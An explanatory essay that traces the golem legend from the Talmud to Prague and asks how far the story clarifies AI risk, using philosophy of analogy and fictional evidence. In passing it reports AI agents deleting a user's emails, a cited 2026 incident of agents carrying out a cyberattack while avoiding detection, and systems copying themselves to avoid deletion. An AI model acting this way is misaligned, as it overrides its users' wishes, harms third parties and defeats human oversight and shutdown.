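# Whether golem stories clarify or mislead reasoning about AI risk

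## What is the golem story, and why is it told about AI?

In Jewish tradition, a golem is a human figure made of clay or earth that a learned man brings to life with letters or a name of God. The Hebrew word means something close to "unformed matter", and the Yiddish form, *goylem*, is also an insult for a clumsy fool. Since the 1960s, scholars, campaigners, rabbis and journalists have compared computers with the golem, and the comparison is now common in writing about artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers treat the tale as an early warning, while others think such stories lead people to expect the wrong kind of machine.

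Most people who mention the golem today mean the Prague version. Its details vary, but in a composite telling, the Jews of Prague lived in fear of attack near the end of the sixteenth century, and their rabbi, Judah Loew ben Bezalel, shaped a huge man from the clay of the Vltava river. He wrote *emet*, "truth", on its forehead, or in other tellings put a parchment with the secret name of God in its mouth, and it stood up. The golem could not speak and had no will of its own. It did heavy work, guarded the ghetto and obeyed the rabbi, who put it to rest before every Sabbath. One Friday he forgot, and the golem grew enormous and went on a rampage. Rabbi Loew rubbed away the first letter of *emet*, which left *met*, "dead", and the golem collapsed into clay. According to rumor, the remains still lie in the attic of the city's Old-New Synagogue.

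The Jewish Museum in Prague's *The Golem of Prague* contains nearly all of this. Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin*, a catalogue essay for a 2016 museum exhibition, adds that only the rabbi could destroy the creature, and that historians do not know how the real Loew, who died in 1609, came to be seen as its maker. What goes wrong varies between versions. In one the rabbi skips a routine shutdown, in another the golem keeps growing, and in a third it does damage by following orders too literally. Schäfer also mentions a version in which the rabbi's wife sets the golem to housework, with bad results. These failures are different, so anyone who cites "the" golem as a warning has already picked a version. Forgetting to switch a machine off, for example, is a lapse of upkeep, and the machine's instructions may have been fine.

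### Three terms

*AI risk* is the chance that AI systems do serious harm because someone misuses them, they do their job badly, or people can no longer direct them. A chatbot that gives a distressed teenager dangerous advice is an everyday case, and the most extreme cases are systems that nobody can stop.

The *specification problem* is the difficulty of stating a goal so that a system pursuing it does what its makers want. Social media feeds are a familiar example. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, describe engineers who gave their software a harmless-sounding goal, to maximize engagement, which is roughly the amount of attention people give an app. The software showed people whatever kept them scrolling, and the result, on their account, was addiction, polarization and false news that no one had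 intended. Researchers still argue about how much of that harm the feeds caused, but the mistake is clear enough. Engagement was a *proxy objective*, a measurable target standing in for what people actually wanted.

The *control problem* is the difficulty of correcting or stopping a capable system once it is acting. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line) to tidy her mailbox. An hour later she sees on her phone that it is deleting emails she needs, and she can't stop it before they are gone. The vague request was a failure of specification, but she also had a control problem because she couldn't stop the deletion, and she would have had that problem even if the agent had gone wrong for some other reason.

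Popular writing often uses "alignment problem" to cover both misunderstood instructions and loss of control. Rabbi Richard Baroff does this in *Is Artificial Intelligence the New ‘Golem’?*, though he asks about each separately. He first asks how people can be sure that a machine understands what they are telling it to do and what they don't intend. He then asks whether they could correct it in time, and whether they could turn it off, as Rabbi Loew did with the golem.

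### Golem Aleph

In 1965, Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, named a computer after the golem. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal’s Robot*, Israel's first computer, the WEIZAC at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, ran its first calculations in 1955 and was failing by 1959. When its successor was ready, Scholem suggested that Chaim Pekeris, who had led the WEIZAC project, call it "Golem Aleph" (Golem Number One). Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name.

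On 17 June 1965, Scholem compared the computer with the golem point by point. The twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet brought the golem to life, while the computer needed only a zero and a one, which he thought the old Kabbalists (Jewish mystics) would have welcomed as a simplification. The name of God powered the golem, and electricity powered the computer. He also acknowledged differences. The computer did not look like a man, and engineers expected computers to shrink, whereas the golem had swollen in its rage. He doubted that the Prague golem could correct its mistakes, but the new one seemed able "in some ways, to learn and to improve himself", and he congratulated its builders on that.

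Scholem also warned that a golem may have "a dangerous tendency to outgrow that control" which its creator has over it, according to *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth*, a Washington Examiner excerpt from the lawyer and writer Michael M. Rosen's book on the subject. Scholem ended by complaining that the institute had never funded his proposed Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic, and told the golem and its creator, "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

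Later writers have treated this as something close to prophecy. Baroff admires Scholem's foresight, and Rosen's Washington Examiner piece credits him with pinpointing the critical issue in modern technology. They are probably reading too much into the speech. It was a ceremonial talk full of jokes, and Scholem gave no reason to think that this computer, or any later one, would escape its makers. He even praised the machine's capacity to improve itself. By contrast, eJewishPhilanthropy's *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*, an opinion piece on AI safety, lists AI systems that improve themselves without human help among the things that make loss of control more likely.

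In the speech, Scholem credited the mathematicians John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener with the "magic" behind the modern golem. Wiener made the comparison too, calling the learning machine a modern counterpart of the Prague golem. *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020), a film-studies article, cites a later example from the novelist Isaac Bashevis Singer, who said in 1984 that people were living in "an epoch of golem-making".

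### "Gollem-class" AI

Harris and Raskin took up the word again in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a talk dated 9 March 2023, just before OpenAI released GPT-4. They abbreviated "Generative Large Language Multi-Modal Model" to GLLMM and pronounced it "Gollem", a pun on "golem". These models generate new material and handle several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound.

They argued for a new name on technical grounds. Vision, speech and text had been separate branches of machine learning, with their own methods and textbooks, until the transformer design arrived in 2017. Researchers could then treat almost anything as a language. An image becomes a sequence of patches, a sound becomes a sequence of small units, and the model learns to predict the missing or next piece. Progress in one branch could therefore spread to all the others. As an example of the output, Raskin showed a picture that a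 model had made from the words "Google soup", in which a plastic mascot was melting in hot broth.

Harris then explained that in the golem tales, inanimate things suddenly gain capacities that nobody built into the clay. He immediately added that he was not describing systems with minds and goals of their own that act in the world. Raskin likewise set aside the scenario in which someone wishes to be the richest person alive and the AI grants the wish by killing everyone else. He called it a real concern, but the talk was about the race between companies to release models before anyone had made them safe.

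So the label uses very little of the Prague story. It includes the surprise of clay that can do things, but not the obedient servant, the rampage or the erased letter. The danger that worried the two speakers also has no single maker at its center, since by their own account no one player can stop a race. A listener who knows the legend may well supply the missing parts anyway, and Harris's hurried caveat suggests that he expected this. The caveat is also out of date, because AI agents now act in the world over many steps. eJewishPhilanthropy's example of why control matters is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face and took steps to avoid detection.

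### Illustration, prediction and moral instruction

Writers ask the golem to do three jobs, often within one article, and the jobs need different support.

The most modest use of the story is illustration. An essay in the journal Sapir calls the golem "something we can think with" and likens the mystics' letter formulas to a programmer's manual. Aish's *AI and the Golem* (2025), a religious commentary, matches three strands of the legend to three worries about AI. The golem that keeps growing stands for systems that copy themselves to avoid deletion, and the golem that turns violent stands for systems whose priorities drift away from those of their makers. The golem that takes orders literally stands for a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips tries to turn the whole planet into them. An illustration only has to fit in the respect the writer is comparing. The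 comparison with the literal golem fits well, but the one with the growing golem is looser, because copying a program creates a second program, whereas the golem only gets bigger.

Using the story to make a prediction requires much more, because it means treating the fact that golems got out of hand as some reason to expect that AI will. Hardly anyone says this outright. Writers tend to imply it, as when Aish says that Jewish folklore had identified the danger centuries before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, or when The Jewish Press' *Grappling with the AI Golem* (2026) tells readers to act before "the AI golem grows too big to be contained". Népszava's *Megállítható-e a Gólem?* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper essay whose title means "Can the Golem be stopped?", keeps the story more separate from the prediction. Its case for worry consists of warnings from researchers and company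 heads, the rush to build data centers, and competition that allows no slowing down. The Prague tale comes only at the end, to raise the question of whether today's far from saintly leaders can restrain what they have made. The case would be about as strong without the golem. The same is true of Harris's case, which he later described in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post. He said the 2023 talk tried to show that one could predict the future AI would bring. He based that prediction on what companies stood to gain and used "Gollem" only as a name for the models.

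Some writers use the tale for moral instruction, to say how people ought to behave, which doesn't require a forecast. Moskovitz (2026), in *AI and Religion*, a post subtitled "Mind Your Golems", holds a company's leaders and shareholders responsible when its AI kills, and users too if they prompt a network of agents to rob a bank. The Jewish Press argues that Modern Orthodox leaders should work out an ethic of AI before they endorse any more study apps. Its complaints include chatbots' errors, their environmental impact and the use of other people's writing without permission, all of which are hard to find in golem stories.

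Writers also draw conflicting morals from the story. Rosen concludes that companies should adopt voluntary guidelines and fit some kind of kill switch, and he fears that many proposed regulations would "unduly shackle the golem". The Népszava essay draws on the same legend but expresses doubt that people pursuing profit or political power will restrain themselves. The rabbi's ability to stop the golem by erasing a letter is compatible with both views, so the choice of policy has to rest on something other than the legend.

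Besides the golem, rabbis have applied religious images to AI that don't involve a rebellious servant. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) reports on an April 2026 meeting between religious leaders and representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI, where Rabbi Joseph Potasnik spoke about the tree of knowledge in the Garden of Eden. He drew the lesson that knowledge without a moral component is dangerous. In the same article, Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone warned that people who credit AI with emotions and a soul risk making an idol of an instrument.

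### What the two sides disagree about

Critics of these stories mostly worry about the *golem frame*, the habit of thinking of AI as one made servant, with one maker, that obeys, grows dangerous and must be unmade. Vudka argues that stories about AI can inspire or limit both engineering and public policy, and that most films on the subject are stuck in a contest between master and slave. Dave Bradley and Kelly Vero, who wrote a book on myths and AI, go further in TechRadar's *If we don't like it, we'll kill it* and say that such tales have shaped some of the technology people later built. Bradley cites a survey in which 69 per cent of UK astronomers said that science fiction had influenced their careers, and an engineer who credits the film computer HAL 9000 as an inspiration for his work on space systems. This evidence makes some influence from fiction plausible, but it doesn't show that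 golem stories had any.

The frame can also mislead readers into expecting either an inert tool or a monster. The first expectation fits Rabbi Yuval Cherlow's use of the word in NEWSru.co.il's *Раввин Юваль Шерло*, a report on a column against "virtual rabbis". He calls the machine a mere "golem" because it has no human responsibility and no inner life. Readers who remember the golem's rampage will expect a monster instead. Either group may be surprised that a chatbot can talk, because the golem is mute in most of the tales. Aish concedes that this difference is crucial, since nobody could reason with a golem or teach it anything.

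Defenders say the golem story makes AI easier to picture. Harris said in the 2023 talk that AI is so abstract, and has so few metaphors rooted in physical experience, that people struggle to grasp how much it could change. A clay giant that takes an order too literally gives them something concrete to picture, and Baroff uses it to introduce the questions of specification and control in a couple of paragraphs, without mathematics. Raskin has since called for an AI counterpart to *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war. In a conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, he and Harris describe the film as having helped President Reagan understand the human stakes of his decisions.

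The comparison is somewhat generous to the golem legend. *The Day After* dramatized weapons that existed and whose effects physicists had measured, whereas the legend has no such knowledge behind it. But its defenders need it only to draw attention to a problem that engineers can then describe properly, not to serve as evidence. Critics reply that people will also absorb the rest of the story, including the single maker and the letter he can always rub out to stop the golem.

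## Which golem is cited as a warning, and how old is the warning?

The idea that a maker can stop a golem by rubbing out a letter is among the older parts of the story. Most of the parts that make the story sound like a warning about machines are much newer, and one dates from the late 19th century or later.

Many writers nevertheless treat the whole legend as ancient, which is hard to believe after reading the texts in date order. Vudka, for example, calls the golem one of the earliest prototypes of AI and says it has carried an anxiety about runaway technology "throughout the ages". He begins its history with a word in the Psalms, and his earliest source for the making of an artificial man is the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and legend.

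### Rava's man and the creature with a knife

The Talmudic passage, from the tractate Sanhedrin, is a few lines long. In Posen Library's translation, *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no answer. Zeira concludes that a colleague made the man and tells him to return to his dust. Two other rabbis study the Book of Creation every Sabbath eve and by doing so create a calf, which they eat.

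Nobody in the passage is afraid of either creature. Rava's man does no harm, and the rabbi who unmakes him isn't the one who made him. The stories support Rava's claim that the righteous could create a world if they wished, so they are about the power of holy men. Moshe Idel, a historian of Jewish mysticism whom Vudka quotes, reads the man's silence in the same way, since a pietist who created a speaking man would have come close to what God did with Adam. The passage doesn't contain the word "golem".

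German Jewish mystics gave the word "golem" its later meaning in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Gershom Scholem describes their ritual in Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, an encyclopedia entry that Idel later extended. The mystics shaped a figure from virgin soil and walked around it reciting combinations of letters, and it came to life. When they walked the other way and recited the letters backward, it sank down again. Scholem thought the rite was an ecstatic experience with a symbolic meaning. He found no early source in which a golem was of any practical use, so those sources are unlikely to contain a warning about a servant that rebels.

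In one medieval story, the golem itself delivers a warning. In a text from about 1170–1250, translated in Sefaria's *What is a Golem?*, the prophet Jeremiah and his son Sira study the Book of Creation for three years and produce a man. The words on his forehead mean "The LORD God is truth". The man is holding a knife and uses it to scrape away the first letter of *emet* ("truth"), so that the words say God is dead. Jeremiah tears his clothes and asks why he did it, and the man answers with a parable about an architect. In another version, recounted by Vudka, the creature begs its makers never to repeat the experiment, and they erase the letter themselves.

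This text is probably the best candidate for an old Jewish warning against making artificial people. But according to Scholem, the creature is warning against idol worship. It also doesn't fit the usual idea of a golem well, since it talks, has more foresight than its makers and wants to die. Rabbi Lightstone's worry that people will make an idol of AI is closer to this text than any argument about kill switches.

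### The servant who grew

According to Scholem, stories of golems that carried out tasks for their makers began to circulate among German Jews in the fifteenth century. Later stories, in which the servant grows until it threatens the household, were first told about Elijah, a rabbi of Chelm in Poland who died in 1583. A Polish mystic wrote about Elijah's golem around 1630–1650, according to EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia.

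Later writers copied the version in a letter by Christoph Arnold, a Christian poet, which the scholar Johann Christoph Wagenseil printed in 1674. *On the Golem of Chelm* (On the Main Line, 2011), a blog post, summarizes the letter, and *The Golem* (Gelbin, 2021), an article on the figure's modern history, gives its context. In Arnold's account, Jews make a small, silent man to help around the house and animate him with the word *emet*. He grows a little every day, and once he is stronger than they are, they become afraid and remove the word's first letter. But Rabbi Elijah's golem grew so tall that he could no longer reach the letter. He ordered it to bend down and pull off his boots so that he could remove the letter. When he did, the golem fell on him and crushed him.

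The story describes a real control problem. The golem grows until its off switch is out of reach, and when Elijah finally gets to it, the shutdown kills him. This happens even though the golem never disobeys or misunderstands an order and the switch works.

Gelbin notes a milder version by Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century rabbi descended from Elijah, in which the golem only slaps its maker. Emden and his father also considered whether such a golem could count toward the quorum of ten for communal prayer under religious law, and they ruled that it couldn't.

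Early in the seventeenth century Samuel Brenz, a convert from Judaism to Christianity, accused Jews of making golems by sorcery. A Jewish writer, Zalman Zvi Aufhausen, replied in 1615 that Jews had lost the ability after Talmudic times, and joked that golems in these lands came from their mothers' bodies and not from clay. Leiman quotes the reply in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* and cautions that Aufhausen was defending Jews against an attack, so his denial may be weak evidence. A century later the Christian scholar Johann Jakob Schudt retold the Chelm tale as an example of sorcery and "Kabbalist lies". Gelbin doubts the common assumption that modern golem tales grew out of an old Yiddish folk culture, and thinks they came at least partly from Christian accounts like these. A writer who presents the Chelm golem as the wisdom of Jewish tradition may be relying on a text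 that outsiders passed along, sometimes with hostile intent.

In 1808 Jakob Grimm, later famous for his fairy tales, published a short summary of the golem story in a journal of the German Romantics. His golem can't speak but understands orders reasonably well. It does all sorts of housework and is never allowed out of the house alone. It grows every day, until the household becomes afraid and rubs out the letter. Gelbin treats the piece as a republication of Arnold's tale. Arnold, Schudt and Grimm therefore printed the same story, so their versions aren't evidence that three communities each noticed the same danger.

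### How Prague got its golem

None of these golems belonged to Rabbi Loew. Leiman, a historian who has tested the supposed proofs that Loew made one, finds no mention of it in Loew's many writings, on his gravestone or in the works of anyone who knew him. This is an argument from silence, but two later omissions strengthen it. In a sermon of 1780, the Prague-born scholar Yedidiah Tiah Weil listed famous golems to show that they had existed close to his own time. He included Elijah's and one by an earlier Prague rabbi, Avigdor Kara, but not Loew's. Saul Berlin, writing in 1784, knew miracle stories about Loew but cited a different rabbi's golem as his example. Leiman concludes that someone first credited Loew with a golem between 1780 and 1835, almost certainly in Prague.

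Researchers have repeatedly moved the first known printed version of the tale to an earlier date. Leiman (2004), in *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London*, put it at 1837 ("Maharal" is the usual Hebrew acronym for Loew). Dekel and Gurley (2017), in *The Accidental Golem Hunters*, reported a notice from 1836 in a Viennese literary magazine. By *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (2025), they had traced the tale to an 1834 comic novel by Seligmann Kohn. An earlier version may still be found, but one from Loew's lifetime would be surprising.

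Kohn put the story in a footnote about the Old-New Synagogue. According to the summary in On the Main Line's *The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (2011), the rabbi animated his clay servant with a paper bearing God's name and kept separate papers for weekdays and the Sabbath. One Friday evening he forgot to take out the weekday paper. When the congregation sang the psalm that begins the Sabbath, the golem caused such an uproar that the building swayed. The rabbi stopped the service and dealt with the paper, the golem calmed down, and the prayers resumed. Kohn gave this as the reason Prague's Jews still paused for fifteen minutes after the psalm.

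Nobody gets hurt in the first known Prague rampage, and the rabbi doesn't destroy the golem. The blogger tentatively suggests that the golem had the Sabbath off, like everyone else, and so didn't have to obey. If that's right, the rampage was more a dispute over whether the golem had to work than a malfunction.

Later tellers escalated the story to the familiar rampage that forces Loew to destroy his servant. But an 1846 collection includes a version by the physician Leopold Weisel, who describes the rabbi as a skilled mechanic and the golem as his automaton. In this version, the rabbi comes to no harm. Gelbin reads the tale as expressing optimism about reason and technical progress.

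### The eyewitness who wasn't there

The Prague golem became a bodyguard in a book by Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi. In Leiman's summary, Loew creates the golem in 1580 to protect Prague's Jews from the blood libel, the false charge that Jews murdered Christians to use their blood in rituals. It serves him until he unmakes it in 1590. Leiman points out that it never kills anyone.

Rosenberg claimed to be publishing an account by Loew's son-in-law. In the foreword, which appears in Posen Library's *The Golem*, he offered readers a treasure that had lain in a library for three hundred years. He said this was the Royal Library in Metz, which never existed. In the book, Loew debates a cardinal who never existed and meets Emperor Rudolf II in 1573, before Rudolf became emperor. Rosenberg took nearly the whole plot of a companion book from a story Arthur Conan Doyle published in 1899, so Loew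 travels to London in 1590 and deals with a jewel thief who has used a camera. Leiman calls the golem book a literary hoax but defends Rosenberg against the charge of fraud, partly because a biography prepared with Rosenberg's help for his seventieth birthday listed the book as folk literature.

Sources disagree about the date of the golem book. Posen Library's *Yudl Rosenberg* gives 1904 for the Hebrew original and 1909 for a reworked Yiddish version, while Gelbin gives 1908. Leiman, who consulted the early editions and reproduces title pages, gives 1909 for the Hebrew, and this date has the best support. The 1904 date may come from confusion with another book connected with Rosenberg, a treatise on divination by lot that Leiman dates to that year and that cites the same imaginary library.

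| Text | Speaks? | Trouble from literal obedience? | Grows? | Harm | Who unmakes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talmud, before about 600 | No | No | No | None | Zeira, not its maker |
| Jeremiah and Ben Sira, about 1170–1250 | Yes | No | No | None | Itself, or its makers after it warns them |
| Elijah of Chelm, printed 1674 | No | No | Yes | Crushes its maker; slaps him in Emden's version | Its maker |
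| Grimm, 1808 | No | No | Yes | Crushes its maker | Its maker |
| Kohn's Prague novel, 1834 | Not mentioned | No | Not mentioned | Shakes a synagogue | Nobody; the rabbi calms it |
| Rosenberg, 1909 | No | Yes, in one episode | No | Punishes plotters, floods a house, kills nobody | Rabbi Loew |

The familiar story, which combines housework, protection and rampage, owes much to film. In *The Golem: How He Came into the World* (1920), the director Paul Wegener has the golem chop wood, defend the ghetto and run amok. Gelbin finds that the film's plot largely follows a story collection by Chaim Bloch, who had plagiarized Rosenberg. The literary scholar Maya Barzilai, quoted by Vudka, says that the versions circulating by the early twentieth century all ended with the golem getting out of control and doing damage. This fairly summarizes the legend most people know, but it doesn't describe Rava's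 man or the creature with the knife.

### Only housework before 1909?

*Golem Revival*, an article by Rosenberg's English translator, Leviant (2008), in the magazine of the National Endowment for the Humanities, says that tales before 1909 had the golem "doing domestic tasks and nothing more". This is mostly right as a description of the golem's job. Arnold's and Grimm's golems help in the house, and Leviant's own examples from the early Prague legend are fetching water and chopping wood. He is also right that Rosenberg changed the legend's direction by giving the golem a community to defend.

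But "nothing more" goes too far. In an 1841 ballad by Gustav Philippson, Loew creates the golem to find the cause of a plague, which turns out to be adultery. The Jewish Encyclopedia (1901–1906) describes golems as carrying messages and mechanically obeying any order. The medieval mystics gave their golem no tasks.

Reading the sentence as a summary of the whole plot would be a further mistake, because the danger is much older than Rosenberg. A story printed 235 years before his 1909 version already had the servant crush its maker. Rosenberg's golem is milder and kills nobody. He changed the golem's purpose, but the runaway servant goes back at least to Chelm.

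### Where the literal-minded golem came from

The most useful golem in modern writing about AI follows its orders literally, with results nobody wanted. It illustrates the specification problem, but it is surprisingly hard to find in the old texts.

A well-known example is the "Golem Genie" in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a chapter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. This imagined genie enforces whatever moral rules people give it. Muehlhauser and Helm explain that they named it after golems because golems in some stories did exactly as told, often with unintended consequences. They cite Idel's 1990 history of the golem for the obedience. Their example of a bad consequence, a golem that polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper, is credited to Terry Pratchett, whose comic fantasy novel *Feet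 of Clay* came out in 1996. Although they cite both sources openly, a reader in a hurry will see a single piece of Jewish folklore and miss that the unintended consequence, which is the part that matters for AI, comes from a modern novelist.

In an online discussion of AI risk, one commenter said they had looked for a traditional version in which the golem follows its instructions beyond their intended meaning, and had found none. The commenter wondered whether people were confusing the golem with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, and blamed Pratchett for having once made the same mistake.

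One candidate comes from Rosenberg's book, in which Loew's wife, worn out by preparations for Passover, gets permission to use the golem. In the retelling in Jewish Magazine's *The Golem and the Passover Connection*, she asks it to fetch water from the well and fill a barrel in the kitchen, and it walks back and forth emptying its bucket. Nobody tells it to stop, and it causes a flood, according to Singer (2014), in *No Mickey Mouse Tale*, an article about the composer Paul Dukas. The golem is carrying out an order with no end point, not acting out of anger or rebellion. So the commenter was wrong if "traditional" includes Rosenberg's book, but apparently right if it covers only older stories.

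The suspicion about the Sorcerer's Apprentice is also fairly well supported. In Goethe's poem of 1797, an apprentice enchants a broom to carry water for his bath and can't make it stop. He splits it with an axe, which makes things worse, and his master has to come back and restore order. Singer finds the likeness to the golem unmistakable and thinks the golem came first. He relies on a report, cited by Scholem, that Goethe heard the golem story on a visit to the Prague ghetto.

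The dates suggest that the golem story borrowed from Goethe, not the reverse. He published the poem 37 years before the earliest known printed tale of Loew's golem and 112 years before Rosenberg's flood. Gelbin traces the theory that Goethe drew on the golem story to Jewish writers in the 1840s, and connects it with their high regard for him. She calls his poem an obvious model for later additions to the story. Goethe could have heard an oral version, since Leiman dates the Prague legend to 1780 at the earliest, but that wouldn't show that the golem he heard about carried water. Nobody has shown that Rosenberg took the flood from Goethe, but doing so would be consistent with his borrowing from Conan Doyle, which Leiman documented.

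### What the dates change

Aish and other writers are partly right that Jewish folklore described the danger centuries before AI. The Chelm tale, in print since 1674, is about a servant that outgrows its maker's ability to switch it off. But the golem that takes orders too literally dates only from about 1908, though Aish presents both golems as part of the same old legend.

Explicit talk of runaway machines is also recent. Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot" in 1920, called the robot "the Golem made flesh by mass production" (quoted in Gelbin). He was writing after the First World War about factories and the arms industry, and he said outright that the products of the human brain had escaped human control. Čapek is therefore a better source than the Talmud for a golem that warns about technology.

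Rosenberg understood that age gives a story authority. Leviant thinks readers were keener to buy the book because they believed the son-in-law had written it, and a manuscript three centuries old carried more weight than a story invented by a living rabbi. Calling the golem an ancient warning has a similar effect on readers today, even when the writer means no harm. It suggests that many generations considered the problem and agreed, when much of the record is people copying one another.

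The lesson is true whether the story dates from 1580 or 1909. An order to fetch water needs a stopping point, and a programmer can confirm this in a few minutes by writing a loop with no exit.

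## When can a story support a claim about the world?

Some lessons that people draw from the legend are much harder to check than the need for a stopping point, such as the claim that developers will be able to shut down a dangerous AI. For claims like that, it matters whether the story itself provides any support.

Some people mistakenly treat what happened to the rabbi as evidence of what will happen to AI companies. Others make the opposite mistake and conclude that a warning about AI is false because it sounds like a golem story. Philosophers have written a good deal about such inferences, and most of their advice is easy to apply.

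### Arguments from analogy

In an *argument from analogy*, we conclude that two things are alike in one way because they are alike in others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, the philosopher Paul Bartha calls the more familiar case the source and the less familiar one the target. In 1785 Thomas Reid used Earth as the source and the other planets as the target to argue that those planets might have life. He reasoned that, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

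The philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy in a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. The usual names for the rows come from John Maynard Keynes's 1921 work on analogy. Known similarities make up the *positive analogy* and known differences the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of features that the source has and the target may or may not have. The inferred feature always starts out neutral, because nobody would need the argument if they already knew the target had it.

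The table below does this for an inference readers might draw from the Prague tale: the maker can stop the golem by erasing a letter, so developers can switch off a dangerous AI.

| | Golem of the tale | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | People made it | People made it |
| Positive | Written symbols set it going | Code and stored numbers set it going |
| Positive | It carries out orders | It carries out instructions |
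| Positive | It can do damage | It can do damage |
| Negative | It is mute | It can hold a conversation |
| Negative | It has one clay body | It can run on many computers |
| Neutral | It doesn't guard its forehead | It may or may not resist a shutdown |
| Inferred | Its maker can stop it by erasing a letter | Its developers can switch it off |

Adding more likenesses, as Scholem did in his 1965 speech, wouldn't necessarily help, because many resemblances are irrelevant. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance makes the conclusion a little more probable unless we know it to be irrelevant. Bartha borrows an example of an irrelevant one from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who noticed that "has the same color as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of lines. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect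 lines of the same length to do so.

Hesse required a causal connection, within the source, between the shared features and the inferred one. Under her rule, the moons in Reid's argument count only if Earth's moon is causally connected to life on Earth. Bartha thinks the rule is on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its color, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted electricity in the laboratory, so he inferred that it would also attract lightning. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the attraction, but they reliably occurred together. The argument was a good one, and he ended it by asking for an experiment.

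Bartha's own account has two conditions. The source must contain a clear connection, such as a cause, a mathematical proof or a dependable correlation, between the shared features and the inferred one. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. If the connection is causal, the target must therefore share the features that produce the result in the source. Other differences don't matter much. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) similarly defines an analogy by relations that hold in both cases, whether or not the things themselves look alike. The golem's clay body is therefore a problem for the shutdown inference only if clay is part of the reason the erasure works.

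Even a good analogy often shows only that an idea deserves investigation. Charles Darwin compared natural selection with the breeding of domestic animals, and wrote that this and other known facts made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree". He then looked for facts that the hypothesis could explain.

### Invented cases

Reid at least started from the fact that Earth has life, and Franklin from the fact that pointed metal attracted electricity in his laboratory. An argument from the golem story starts from something a storyteller made up, such as the rabbi's ability to stop the golem.

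Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety, objected in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) to treating invented events as evidence of what is likely to happen. He complained that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He pointed out that a good story and a good forecast have to meet different requirements. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch, though such an extinction may be much more likely than heroes fighting off robots.

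Even an author who sincerely wanted to forecast would have to pick a single course of events for the plot, whereas a real forecast assigns probabilities to several. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent. The number of tales in which a creation escapes its maker therefore reflects how often authors choose that ending, and isn't evidence of how often creations would escape.

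A little probability theory makes the point more exact. When someone learns something new, the odds they give to a claim should change like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose storytellers would put a rampage in nine out of ten golem tales if artificial servants were dangerous, and in just as many if the servants were harmless, because audiences enjoy rampages. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so hearing a tale with a rampage should not change the listener's odds that artificial servants are dangerous.

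The fraction need not be exactly 1. Yudkowsky allows that an author's choice can carry some weight if it reflects the author's best forecast. On that basis, Čapek's play deserves more weight than Kohn's comic novel. Copied tales, such as Schudt's and Grimm's, add almost no evidence to the original.

Each uncertain detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely to be true. Suppose a scenario settles ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is one machine or many and whether it can speak. If each answer has an even chance of being right, and the answers don't affect one another, the whole scenario has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. Yudkowsky treats *The Matrix* as settling about a hundred such questions, so a person would need a great deal of evidence to justify even singling it out for discussion. But Musa Giuliano (2020) warns in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language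 of Artificial Intelligence* that people tend to find a scenario more believable when a storyteller fills in the details.

Stories can also mislead people who don't believe them. Yudkowsky observes that *Terminator* audiences didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the film's nuclear war, but they do bring the film up in argument as they might a historical event. He writes that the film is "not believed, but it is cognitively available". The possibilities that come to mind first are then the ones a scriptwriter chose, and a conversation about whether AI will be like *The Matrix* may never get to what other kinds of AI people could build. Similarly, someone who begins with the golem will probably ask whether the servant will rebel, and may not think to ask whether there could be more than one. How strongly stories affect beliefs in practice is a question for experiments.

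### Stories that don't claim to be evidence

Many people who tell the golem story would reply that they made no claim about how often golems run amok. They are using it as an *intuition pump*, a thought experiment meant to draw out a judgment rather than prove a fact. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who coined the term, says of them in Edge's *Intuition Pumps*, "They're not arguments, they're stories."

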